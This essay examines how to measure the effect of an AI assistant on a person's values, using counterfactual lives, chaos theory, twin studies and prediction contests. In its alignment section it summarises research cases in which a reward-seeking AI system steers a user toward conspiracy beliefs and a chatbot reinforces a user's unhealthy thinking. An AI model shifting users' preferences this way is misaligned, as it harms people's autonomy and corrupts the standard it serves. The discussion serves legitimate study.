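# What a person would have come to value: sensitivity to small events, indeterminate counterfactuals, and comparing distributions of lives

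## The question: how would her values have developed without the AI?

Families, schools, workplaces and tools influence how people's values change over their lives, and AI systems now do too. Working out how much an AI system has changed a particular person's values requires comparing the values she has with those she would have had without it. Nobody can observe the values she would have had, and some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what they would have been. The problem comes up in research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences and values. If a system changes the values it is supposed to serve, judging it requires a standard it has not influenced, and the life the person would have led without it is an obvious candidate.

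### Ines, and the terms

Ines is an invented person. At 18 she starts using an AI assistant, first for coursework and later, over many years, for advice about jobs, money, family quarrels and how to vote. At 40, when the needs of her own community compete with the needs of strangers, she either puts her community first (a score of -1) or gives strangers equal weight (a score of +1). The signs are only labels and don't imply that +1 is better. How much did the assistant change her values?

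A *value*, here, is something a person cares about in a general and fairly lasting way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that are means to some outcome, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Ines's score belongs to the last layer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines preferences more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a liking or disliking for something. An assistant that gets Ines to switch music apps has changed a preference in that sense, but may not have changed her values.

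Her *value trajectory* is a sequence of states describing what she cares about, one for each year from 18 to 40. The score at 40 is only the last entry. Two lives can both end at +1 even if she has held that view since she was 20 in one and came to it at 39 in the other.

An *AI policy* is a rule for how an AI system behaves towards people, or for whether and how someone deploys it. The first part comes from machine learning. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), for instance, a policy uses the items a user has seen and chosen so far to choose the next batch to show her. The second part covers decisions by companies and governments, so "Ines gets the assistant as sold" and "Ines gets no assistant" are both policies.

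The *baseline* is the situation we compare with life under an AI policy. It need not be a life without AI. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, allow the same help given in a different way, or help given later. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, wanted to know how a user's preferences would shift "naturally", meaning how they would shift if she could see all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. No such user exists, so they settled for one who receives recommendations at random.

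The size of the assistant's effect depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose Ines is at +1 at age 40, and would have been at -1 with no assistant and at +1 with a patient human mentor. The assistant moved her by 2 points compared with having no assistant and by 0 points compared with having the mentor, and both figures are correct.

A *counterfactual* is a statement of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened", where A did not happen. An example is "if Ines had never used the assistant, she would have put her own community first at 40". The "if" part is the *antecedent*. A *divergence* is a number that measures how far apart two trajectories are, or two collections of possible trajectories. It is zero when they do not differ. For a single pair of scores at 40, the size of the difference is enough, and it can only be 0 or 2. Richer comparisons have several possible measures, including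 Kanwal and Tran's distance between the average preference states under two policies.

### Why not compare her with her younger self?

It would be much easier to set Ines at 40 beside Ines at 18, since both of them exist at some point. The trouble is that people change anyway. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list practice, fatigue, forgetting, feedback and exposure to other resources as things that alter a person with no AI present, and they conclude that the comparison has to be with another trajectory and not with a fixed starting point. Suppose that at 18 Ines puts her own community first. Four histories are then possible:

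| Score at 18 | Score at 40 with the assistant | Score at 40 without it | Change since 18 | Difference the assistant made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | +1 | -1 | +2 | +2 |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | 0 | -2 |

The before-and-after figure is right in the first and third rows and wrong in the other two. In the second row, Ines changes, but she would have changed without the assistant too. The fourth row is the easiest to miss because Ines thinks the same at 40 as she did at 18, but without the assistant she would have come to a different view.

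The gap between two lives can also grow or shrink over time because either life changes. If the gap is 2 points when she is 30 and nothing when she is 40, perhaps the assistant's effect on her wore off, or perhaps the other Ines came to the same values ten years later. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. They found that a change in the gap between these people and a comparison group over the following two months may come from movement in either group.

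Such experiments compensate for the missing second life by studying many people. Researchers randomly assign some people to the assistant and the rest to the baseline, follow both groups, and use the difference between the group averages to estimate the average effect. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, this doesn't give the effect on any one person, since nobody observes the same individual under both conditions. An individual's effect can differ greatly from the average. An average effect of zero is equally consistent with the assistant moving nobody and with it moving a quarter of its users from -1 to +1 and another quarter from +1 to -1. A trial with a thousand people in each group could estimate the average well without showing which row of the table is Ines's.

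### Why alignment researchers ask

Much of alignment research has treated human preferences as fixed, trying to find out what people want and then build a system that pursues it. Franklin and colleagues argue that any such attempt is futile unless it takes into account that AI can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how the assumption of fixed preferences fails. In their toy case, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Before he believes them, Bob rates the first such step at -100. Once he believes, he rates each further step at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in is therefore 100 points ahead after three steps, and for any horizon longer than two steps its best strategy is always to influence him. This can happen without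 anyone intending it, because the system scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment.

Asking Bob afterwards does not help, because by then he approves. Nor is it safe to hold on to his first set of preferences for good. The same paper has a therapy chatbot whose designers fix its goal by what a user called Charlie wants at the outset. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. So the earlier self and the later self are both doubtful judges. What the person would have come to want without the system is a third point of reference, and it does not belong to either of them. (It has its own problems. Kanwal and Tran note that a trajectory with no intervention may already contain addiction or discrimination, which is a reason not to treat the baseline as an ideal.)

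The researcher Nora Ammann calls the general worry the "value change problem". *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann's series of essays, starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can influence how people's values change and will become better able to do so. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, starts from the same premises. Ammann concludes that alignment has to guard against AI systems illegitimately causing changes in people's values and against their preventing legitimate changes.

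The third premise matters most here. It is only that AI *can* affect how people's values change, which is hard to dispute. An assistant can alter what people read, whom they listen to and which conclusions they come across first, and all of these influence what they end up valuing. But identifying either of Ammann's failures requires at least a rough estimate of the size of the effect, which the premise doesn't give. Saying that the assistant caused a change implies that it would not have happened otherwise (the first row of the table), while saying that the assistant prevented a change implies that it would have happened (the fourth row). Whether the change was legitimate is a further question, since even a large difference, such as the one a good teacher makes, can be legitimate.

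Researchers who study actual conversations face the same issue on a smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes instructions for deciding whether an AI system has distorted a user's value judgments. The instructions exclude "genuine moral learning", in which the user thinks over what the AI wrote and feels that the resulting view is authentically her own, even if she has changed her position. They also exclude confusion or regret about values that comes from elsewhere, such as therapy, a religious community or other people. This is a sensible way to read a transcript, but the reader still has to attribute a change to one cause among several, and can only judge one interaction at a time. If the assistant nudged Ines slightly in each of several thousand conversations, a reader might find no distortion in any of them.

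Carroll and colleagues ask the question about a single person most directly in an appendix to the 2022 paper. Most of that paper is about predicting how a user's preferences would develop from now on under a new recommender, given her history so far. But the old recommender has already affected her preferences and may have moved them to an extreme, so they also wanted to "turn back time" and ask how a specific user's preferences would have shifted under the other policy from the very beginning. Their records don't contain the true answer for any user, so they estimate it with a model that infers her initial preferences and then simulates forward. The question about Ines's score is the same, but over 22 years instead of a few rounds of recommendations.

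### Two difficulties

One obstacle is that the answer may depend on tiny details. In the life without the assistant, Ines might miss a train at 22, meet a woman on the platform who runs a refugee charity, go to work for her, and be at +1 by the age of 40. If she left home thirty seconds earlier, she would catch the train and end up at -1. Removing the assistant from her life at 18 changes the timing of many mornings. How often lives are like this is an empirical question, but if they often are, nobody could work out her score in the life without the assistant, however good the model or long the record.

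Indeterminacy is a different obstacle. A counterfactual is *indeterminate* when the facts don't settle whether it is true or false. Even an observer who knew the history of every particle in the actual world, and every law governing them, might be unable to say what Ines would have valued without the assistant. The supposition that she had no assistant doesn't specify what she did with the hours she now spends on it. And if some events in that other life are a matter of *objective chance*, meaning a probability that is a feature of the world and not a result of someone's ignorance, nothing in the actual world fixes how they would have turned out. Whether this counterfactual is indeterminate depends on what makes counterfactuals true, and philosophers disagree about that.

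Not knowing the answer to a question is different from the question having no answer. If a tossed coin is hidden under a cup, it shows either heads or tails, and someone who has not looked does not know which. But if a coin was never tossed, we can still ask how it would have landed. If the toss would have been a matter of chance, then arguably neither "heads" nor "tails" is the right answer, and no amount of investigation would change that.

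Either difficulty can arise without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both leave a researcher unable to say what Ines's other score would have been. In a world without chance, the laws and the exact state of things at one moment fix everything afterwards. If we describe the alternative life in such a world completely, down to the last molecule on the morning she does not install the assistant, her score at 40 has one definite value. That score might still flip if a single molecule started somewhere else, so it is sensitive to small events without being indeterminate, and the only obstacle to knowing it is that nobody can do the calculation.

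For the reverse case, suppose that small events never matter to Ines's values. Without the assistant, she would have entered a public draw for a place abroad, run by a device with an irreducible fifty-fifty chance. She would have ended at +1 if she won and at -1 if she lost, and small events such as a missed train would have changed neither the odds nor what followed from the result. In her actual life she never entered, so the device never ran for her. There may therefore be no fact about which score she would have had, even though her values are not sensitive to small events. A loosely worded antecedent can also leave the question without a single answer, even when no chance is involved. "Without the assistant" might mean with a human mentor, who would reliably have led her to +1, or with nobody at all, which would reliably have left her at -1. Specifying the baseline removes this second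 kind of indeterminacy, but not the kind that comes from the draw.

The difference also affects how to read a probability. Suppose a model like that of Carroll and colleagues gives a 70 per cent probability that Ines would have been at -1. If there is a fact about her other life, the figure is how confident we should be about it, and better data could move it towards 0 or 100. If there is no such fact, the figure must describe something else, such as the chances she would have faced, and even a perfect model might still give 70 per cent.

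One proposal is to compare how probable each possible value trajectory is under one AI policy and under another, rather than comparing the life Ines has with one other life. If her probability of being at +1 at age 40 is 0.7 with the assistant and 0.4 without it, the assistant raises that probability by 0.3.

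## What it would mean for a life to depend chaotically on small events

*Chaos* has a narrower meaning in mathematics than in everyday speech, where people tend to use it, or "the butterfly effect", for cases like a missed train that leads to a new career. One such case is not enough to show chaos in the mathematical sense. The property that matters for Ines is *sensitive dependence*, which means that two nearly identical starting states move apart at an exponential rate, and that this happens from almost every starting state.

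### How fast a small gap grows

Call the gap between two starting states d. In a system with sensitive dependence, the gap after a time t is roughly

d × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which very small gaps grow. If λ is positive they grow, and if it is negative they shrink. The time a gap takes to grow by a factor of e is 1/λ, the Lyapunov time.

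The standard example is a set of three equations from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*. They describe, in very simplified form, a layer of fluid heated from below. With the usual settings they are:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how strongly the fluid circulates, and y and z describe its temperature pattern. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025) gives λ for this system as about 0.906, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 model time units.

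Suppose two runs start 0.0001 apart. The gap has to grow by a factor of 100,000 to reach 10, which is comparable to the system's ordinary swings. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, and dividing by 0.906 gives about 13 time units. In general, if D is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the *prediction horizon* is ln(D/d)/λ.

| Starting gap | Growth needed to reach 10 | Time needed |
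|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10^5 | 12.7 |
| 0.0000001 | 10^8 | 20.3 |
| 10^-10 | 10^11 | 28.0 |
| 10^-13 | 10^14 | 35.6 |

Each row starts with a gap a thousand times smaller than the row above, and gains only about 8 time units. Still, the table could continue forever. Schötz and Boers built a method that learns the Lorenz system from noise-free observations. It forecast the system for 36 Lyapunov times, and for 105 with more data at much higher numerical precision. So chaos doesn't rule out long forecasts in this model, but they require a lot of data and very high precision.

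The exponent is also only an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of an error that grows by factors of 4 and 3, shrinks to a third of its size, then grows by factors of 4 and 2. After five steps it is 32 times its original size, an average factor of 2 per step, even though it shrank in the third step. *Time-Lagged Recurrence* (2024) confirms that predictability in the Lorenz system, too, depends on where the system starts and how far ahead one looks.

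The growth cannot continue indefinitely. If the formula held for 40 time units, a gap of 0.0001 would become more than 500 billion, but two states of the Lorenz system in its long-run motion are never 100 apart. Lorenz showed that in systems of this kind, friction and heat loss drain energy faster than the heating supplies it when the state is far enough out, so every trajectory ends up in a bounded region. Inside that region, the motion keeps stretching small gaps and folding the trajectories back. Once the gap is about as large as the region allows, it goes up and down irregularly, much like the distance between two states picked at random. The exponent therefore gives the rate of growth only while the gap is small.

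### Chance, path dependence and thresholds

Chaos is deterministic. Suppose Ines leaves the library a minute later than she otherwise would. She talks to a different person in the queue for coffee, hears about a different party, and by the end of the year the two versions of her have had almost no encounters in common. Yet if nothing in her life were a matter of objective chance, restarting either version from exactly the same conditions would produce exactly the same life.

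If chance affects events, a life restarted from exactly the same state could still go differently. For example, a woman who won a draw for a place abroad might lose the draw in the rerun.

It is hard to tell chaos from chance by observation. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that electrical recordings of the whole brain behave unpredictably, but that researchers can seldom say whether chaos or noise is responsible. Modellers often don't try to distinguish the two. *RASE*, a model of academic careers, treats an invitation to join someone's grant proposal, or a serious illness in the family, as a random event. This is reasonable for events nobody can foresee, and it leaves open whether they happened by objective chance.

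*Path dependence* means that early steps constrain later ones. If Ines drops mathematics at 16, she can't easily become an engineer at 25. The early difference doesn't have to grow, and it may have been large to begin with. Researchers who study whole lives often describe them this way. *Life Course Nature Exposure and Mental Health Outcomes*, for example, calls life trajectories "sticky", meaning that they reinforce themselves and are hard to change. Stickiness makes the later part of a life easier to predict from the earlier part. In a chaotic system, by contrast, an imperfect record of the start becomes less and less useful for prediction. If the system is also mixing, even the odds of broad outcomes eventually stop depending on that record, as Park explains in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*.

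A *threshold* between two stable outcomes is easy to mistake for chaos. Imagine someone who can't decide whether to leave the church she grew up in. If she leans towards staying, she sees more of the people who want her to stay, and her leaning gets stronger. If she leans towards leaving, she sees less of them and drifts away. A chance remark could settle the matter this month, but the same remark two years later would make no difference.

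A simple equation behaves like this. Let x be her leaning, with −1 for firmly out and +1 for firmly in, and let it change at the rate x − x³. Starting points of 0.001 and −0.001 separate exponentially at first and end up 2 apart. Starting points of 0.3 and 0.4 both move to +1, so the gap between them eventually vanishes. A small difference can change where she ends up only if she starts near zero, and once she is close to −1 or +1, small gaps shrink.

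A threshold or path dependence could explain what happened with Ines's train just as well as chaos could. For her life to be chaotic, small differences would have to grow on nearly every ordinary morning, even when nothing memorable happened. Career research sometimes uses "chaos" more loosely. The "chaos theory of careers", described in *How digital communications contribute to shaping the career paths of youth*, holds that outside factors can influence a career more than personal ones. That may well be true, but it doesn't imply anything about how fast small differences grow.

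### From small disturbances to convictions

According to the argument that lives are sensitive to small events, a small disturbance changes the weather and the timing of daily events. That timing affects whom a person meets, and the people she meets affect her work, marriage and religion, which in turn affect her values.

The physics behind the weather is fairly well understood, though not settled. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the physicist Tim Palmer (2024) points out that the real atmosphere may be harder to predict than Lorenz's three equations. Forecast errors in the position and strength of large weather systems double about every three days, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds double faster still. Each time a forecasting model's grid is made finer, the forecast therefore gains less time. If a model is good for 7 days, the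 first halving of the grid adds 3.5 days, and each later halving adds half as much as the one before, the total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), which never exceeds 14 days. More precision can always extend the forecast in Lorenz's model, but on this account no forecast of the atmosphere lasts beyond about two weeks, however small the initial error.

There is a separate dispute about whether a disturbance as small as a butterfly can matter. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in *Butterfly effects* that it can't cause a tornado, because friction between molecules damps out such tiny motions before they spread. Palmer replied that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved this, and that recent work suggests even the motions of single molecules could matter. An earlier paper by Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), *The real butterfly effect*, is more cautious. It describes evidence for disturbances that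 are small compared with the weather but still large compared with the scales at which friction dominates, and an effect that comes and goes.

The argument about Ines does not require a disturbance as small as a butterfly's to change the weather. Her car moves far more air than a butterfly does, and the 22 years between 18 and 40 contain more than 500 fortnights. Her own timetable changes regardless of the weather, because without the assistant she spends her mornings differently from the start. Changes in the weather spread the disturbance to people who have never heard of her, by delaying their buses and cancelling their picnics.

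Small differences in timing can change whom a person meets. In *The Psychology of Chance Encounters and Life Paths* (1982), the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that chance encounters play a prominent role in the course of human lives and that psychology had neglected them. In a chance encounter, each person arrives through a separate chain of causes and only the crossing of the two chains is unplanned, so such encounters could happen even in a world with no objective chance. Bandura restated the argument in *Social Cognitive Theory* (1989) with the example of an editor who came to a talk on the psychology of chance encounters and took a seat as the hall was filling up. The woman in the next seat was a psychologist, and the two later married. Had the editor come in slightly earlier or later, they would probably not have met.

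Timing has much less influence on what *kind* of person someone meets. Bandura's example is that members of a delinquent gang and college students meet different sorts of people on an ordinary day. If Ines catches a later train to the same university, she meets other students, many of whom resemble the ones she missed.

Chance encounters can clearly alter a person's work and marriage, as they did for Bandura. In recollections published by Macmillan, he described picking up a course catalogue that another student had left on a library table, enrolling in psychology to fill a gap in his timetable, and finding his profession. Later, a friend's lateness delayed a round of golf, and Bandura caught up with two women playing ahead. He met one of them, his future wife, in a sand trap.

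These stories show what can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. People retell the encounter that led to a marriage and forget the hundreds of lectures where they sat beside a stranger without consequence. Bandura wrote that many encounters affect people only slightly, while some have lasting effects and others set people on a new path. Which of these happens depends on the person's inclinations and social surroundings. In *A qualitative study of graduate student emotional and cognitive processing* (2025), only some of the graduate students who talked about chance events in their training had changed their career intentions afterwards.

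The step from a changed life to changed values has the least support. Bandura's stories cover only whom people married and what work they did. Nobody knows whether Bandura would have married someone else but held much the same views if the friend had been on time for golf. A spouse, an employer or a congregation surely influences what a person cares about, but, as Bandura wrote, people also choose their activities and associates partly by the preferences they already have. If Ines already leans towards helping strangers, she may find her way to people who agree with her from several starting points, and her choices will then tend to undo the effect of a chance meeting.

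Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on this step. Suppose that Ines's life without the assistant contains 1,000 encounters that her actual life does not, and that 1 in 100 of them changes her work, marriage or creed. That makes 10 major changes, so her life story is certainly different. If 1 in 5 of those changes also reverses her view about her own community and strangers, we should expect 2 reversals by the time she is 40. If only 1 in 100 does, we should expect 0.1, and her score will most likely be the same in both lives. A large number of small events can therefore produce major changes even when each event rarely causes one, but her view is still unlikely to reverse if major changes almost never reverse it.

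### Why a chaotic life need not mean chaotic values

A person's values depend on her life, but many different lives can produce the same values. Two versions of Ines might have different friends, live in different cities and work for different charities, and both still conclude that strangers count as much as neighbours.

This could happen through averaging. Suppose her view, on a continuous scale, is the average of the views of 100 people who influence her, drawn independently from the same milieu, and that views in that milieu have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. In the other life she meets 100 entirely different people. The typical difference between the two averages is only about 0.14. If a single spouse or mentor made up half of the average, and the other 99 people shared the rest, the typical difference would be about 0.71. Averaging keeps her values similar across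 the two lives only if no one person has too much influence, and Bandura's examples are about people who had a great deal of it.

In a life like this, a tiny initial gap in Ines's values might still grow exponentially for a while, giving a positive exponent, but it would level off while still small. A positive exponent alone would therefore not be enough to conclude that small events determine what she ends up caring about. The effect of a small event also depends on how close she is to a dividing line. A shift of 0.14 would flip her score from −1 to +1 if she were nearly undecided, but would not change it if she had firm views.

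Some chaotic physical systems are partly predictable. *How to test for partially predictable chaos* (2016) examined the Lorenz equations with the parameter usually set to 28 raised to values near 181, and found a regime between strong chaos and regular motion. In this regime, nearby trajectories separate exponentially at first but then stay fairly close together for a very long time. Weather forecasters also predict large, slow patterns better than details. Buizza and colleagues report in *Living with the butterfly effect* that month-ahead forecasts at the European weather centre ECMWF have improved most noticeably for large-scale events that change slowly. Values might likewise change slowly and be more predictable than the details of a life, though this is an analogy and not evidence about people.

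Brains give a more direct reason to expect some stability. AI Impacts reports that chaos among neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. It also accepts that some human behaviour is clearly predictable, perhaps because the relevant processes are not chaotic or because their statistics are stable. If instability among neurons carried over directly to convictions, two copies of Ines that differed only by one misfiring neuron at breakfast could disagree about politics by lunchtime. Her views last from day to day, so something must dampen most of that instability, but it may or may not keep her views the same if she had married someone else.

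### What it would take to measure an exponent for values

Ines's score at 40 can't be used to estimate λ, because two such scores either agree or differ by 2, so there is never a small gap to follow. Researchers would need a finer scale. If a questionnaire scored people from 0 to 100 with an error of about 5 points, it couldn't detect gaps much below 5, and no gap could exceed 100. Researchers could then observe growth by a factor of at most 20, or about 3 Lyapunov times, compared with a factor of 100,000 in the Lorenz example.

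They would also need pairs of people who start out with nearly the same circumstances as well as values, or a record of one person long enough for her to return close to an earlier state. They would have to measure each pair many times before the gap reached its maximum, and repeat this for many pairs, because the exponent is an average over starting points. They would also have to rule out independent random shocks, which drive two people apart too. The typical gap then grows with the square root of time, so it doubles when the elapsed time quadruples, but with only a few noisy measurements this looks the same as exponential growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that one can fit an exponential to any growth in uncertainty, and that strictly speaking the exponent applies only to infinitely small gaps.

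Existing records fall far short of this. *Evaluating the evidence for models of life course socioeconomic factors* (2005), a review of research on social circumstances and heart disease, notes that life-course studies typically collect information at two or three points in time. Two points are too few to test for exponential growth, because an exponential curve can be fitted exactly to any two positive gaps. Diaries cover many more points in time. *Theorising Human Development in Adult Life* (2025) draws on the diaries of two men. It follows one of them, a librarian called Ernest, over about 25 years, as his interest in photography and nature faded while his mother was ill and revived after her death. But Ernest has no near-copy to compare him with, and the share of a diary devoted to photography is at best an indirect measure of the writer's values. Ines's value trajectory has 23 entries,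 whereas *Time-Lagged Recurrence* used 100,000 time steps for the Lorenz system, which has only three variables.

No one appears to have data that meet these conditions, so even the sign of λ for human values is unknown. Twin studies, long-running panel surveys and experiments that run the same social world several times can't determine that sign, but they are relevant to the rougher question of how often small events change what people end up valuing.

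## How far values in fact turn on small events

Identical twins who grow up together are about as close as people come to living one life twice. They have nearly the same genes, the same parents and the same home, yet they end up with somewhat different values. The size of those differences gives a first estimate of how much their values depend on things that happened to only one twin.

### Twins who share a home

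Twin researchers divide the differences between people into three parts. A is the part due to genes, C is the part due to the home the twins share, and E is everything else. Identical twins have A and C in common, so the correlation between their scores is A + C. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences, so their correlation is A/2 + C. E is 1 minus the identical twins' correlation, so it measures how much identical twins differ. This holds even if parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, as critics often argue, though that would distort the split between A and C.

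*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* gives these estimates:

| Measure | Genes (A) | Shared home (C) | Everything else (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Altruism | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Trust in other people | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Right-wing authoritarianism is a readiness to obey authorities and to punish people who defy convention. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. The shared home accounts for almost a third of the differences between people in authoritarianism, but for very little of the differences in social dominance orientation.

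Research on values proper mostly uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which has two dimensions. One runs from self-transcendence (concern for others) to self-enhancement (concern for one's own success and status), and the other from conservation to openness to change. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant estimates it reports for the share of variation due to additive genetic differences range from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and the shared home generally matters less than genes.

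That range is wide enough to call for caution about any single figure, and studies of children of similar ages disagree too. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, questioned 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Genes accounted for 34 per cent of the differences in openness versus conservation and 49 per cent of those in self-transcendence versus self-enhancement, and E accounted for the rest. *Values in Middle Childhood* reports no genetic effect on openness to change, and attributes 19 per cent of the differences to the shared home and 81 per cent to E. *Phenotypic genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* covers 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33, and reports that genes accounted for roughly 11 to 38 per cent of the differences in nine of ten narrower values. Religion seems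 to be a partial exception to the weak effect of the home. *Human values*, which covers 157 identical and 74 fraternal twins, reports that the shared home mattered for religiosity but had a negligible effect on conservatism, materialism, harmony and intellectualism.

E also includes measurement error, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* states. If one twin ticks the wrong box, the two can look different even if they aren't. Suppose a fifth of the variation in altruism scores is error, which would not be unusual for a short questionnaire. Then 0.20 of the 0.60 in the table is error and 0.40 is real. Real differences make up 0.80 of the total variation, so E accounts for 0.40/0.80, or half, of them.

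In that case identical twins' true levels of altruism correlate at 0.5. Splitting the population at the median, with the lower half at −1 and the upper half at +1, gives something like Ines's score. If true levels follow a bell curve, two people whose levels correlate at r are on opposite sides with probability arccos(r)/π. For r = 0.5 this is one in three, compared with one in two for strangers. The same correction for authoritarianism gives a correlation of about 0.78, which puts about 22 per cent of twin pairs on opposite sides.

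So a person with Ines's genes and upbringing could quite easily have ended up on the other side. E doesn't show how much of this is due to small events, because it combines large events, such as a car crash at 16, with small ones, such as a chance seat in a lecture hall. It also leaves out some small events. For example, if the family moved to a particular town because of a misread advertisement, that counts as shared home. And twins who talk every week may keep each other's views similar, which two alternative versions of Ines could not do.

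The scales also don't match Ines's question. Schwartz distinguishes benevolence, concern for people close to you, from universalism, concern for everyone, but groups both under self-transcendence. Ines's choice between her own community and strangers is a choice between these two values, so a study that reports only self-transcendence could give both versions of her the same score.

### Identical animals in identical tanks

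Experimenters can control animals' surroundings much more tightly than people's. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* annotates a paper by Freund and colleagues (2013), who put 40 inbred female mice, four weeks old, in one large cage with several levels and tracked them for three months with 20 antennas. They measured each mouse's roaming entropy, which is high if the mouse spreads its time evenly over the whole cage and low if it keeps to a few spots. The variance between mice in cumulative roaming entropy was 22 times as large at the end as in the first of four periods.

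That figure could be large without any divergence, because the measure is a running total. If every mouse had kept exactly to its first-period rate, each total would have quadrupled and the variance would have grown 16-fold. Better evidence of divergence is that a mouse's first-period score did not significantly predict how fast its total grew afterwards (p = 0.074), although with 40 mice a modest link remains possible. If there was no link, and each mouse kept to a new, steady rate from the second period on, the variance of those later rates would have to be about 2.3 times that of the first-period rates. New differences therefore seem to have emerged in the cage, but they were not enormous.

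Nobody knows what started the differences among the mice. Freund and colleagues suggest leftover genetic differences, random variation in how genes are switched on, and small perturbations. A perturbation might lead one mouse to explore a little more, giving it different experiences that change its brain. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, a follow-up, proposes the same kind of self-reinforcement. This mechanism is plausible, but the growth in variance doesn't establish it. The mice also lived together, so each was part of the others' environment.

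The Amazon molly allows a cleaner test because it reproduces by cloning and needs no parental care, so researchers can isolate each fish on the day of its birth. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, raised 26 of them in identical tanks and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. On the first day, stable differences between individuals already accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Fish that were faster in week 1 tended to be faster in week 10, and the differences widened gradually in between.

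These results show small initial differences growing. But a record of a fish's first day still helped predict its behaviour ten weeks later, and its behaviour became easier to predict from earlier weeks as it aged. The fish seem to have settled into individual habits. The differences may also have arisen before birth, or in the hours before the researchers moved the fish to their tanks.

Changing the environment made little difference to how much individual fish varied in behaviour. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, gave some mollies more company than others and found no effect on how much individuals varied. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 mollies for their first four weeks. Some lived in water that carried the smell of a predator. The researchers fed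 the predator a small fish twice a week so that the water also carried alarm chemicals. The threat changed average behaviour but not the size of the differences between individuals. The mother's identity strongly affected swimming speed, an effect that the 2022 experiment, with only 8 mothers, had not detected.

Although swimming speed and roaming are not values, the animals show that individuals with the same genes and surroundings can still turn out different. This makes it less surprising that human twins differ.

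### A contest to predict children's lives

If a few well-known facts about a childhood fixed what followed, a good model should be able to predict it. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this with a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and many collaborators published the results in 2020. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, reports that 160 teams took part. They received data from birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, which the organisers had withheld.

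To predict school grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information per child and 2,121 children to learn from. The best model had an R² of 0.19, where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so the best model's errors were only about 10 per cent smaller than those from guessing the average. The teams also predicted the other five outcomes poorly, including eviction and a parent's layoff, though none of the six outcomes was a value.

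Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, wanted to know why. They divided the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among children with identical data. No model can remove it without new information about them. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average for such children, and more cases or a better model can reduce it. The team then held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had been far from the prediction. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

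The stories are quite different. Bella's father died suddenly after she was 9, too late to appear in the data the teams used. Her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades suffered. Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. Lola did better than predicted, and an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother's life was in disorder. Hennessey, who did much worse, had answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest option on the form, but the relationship was far worse than that.

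Of these four stories, only Charles's clearly depends on a small event, and its effect didn't last. His mother banned the basement, and he reported getting As in his later years at school. A parent's death is a large event. Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's mother were already present before the predictions began, and a survey could in principle have recorded them better.

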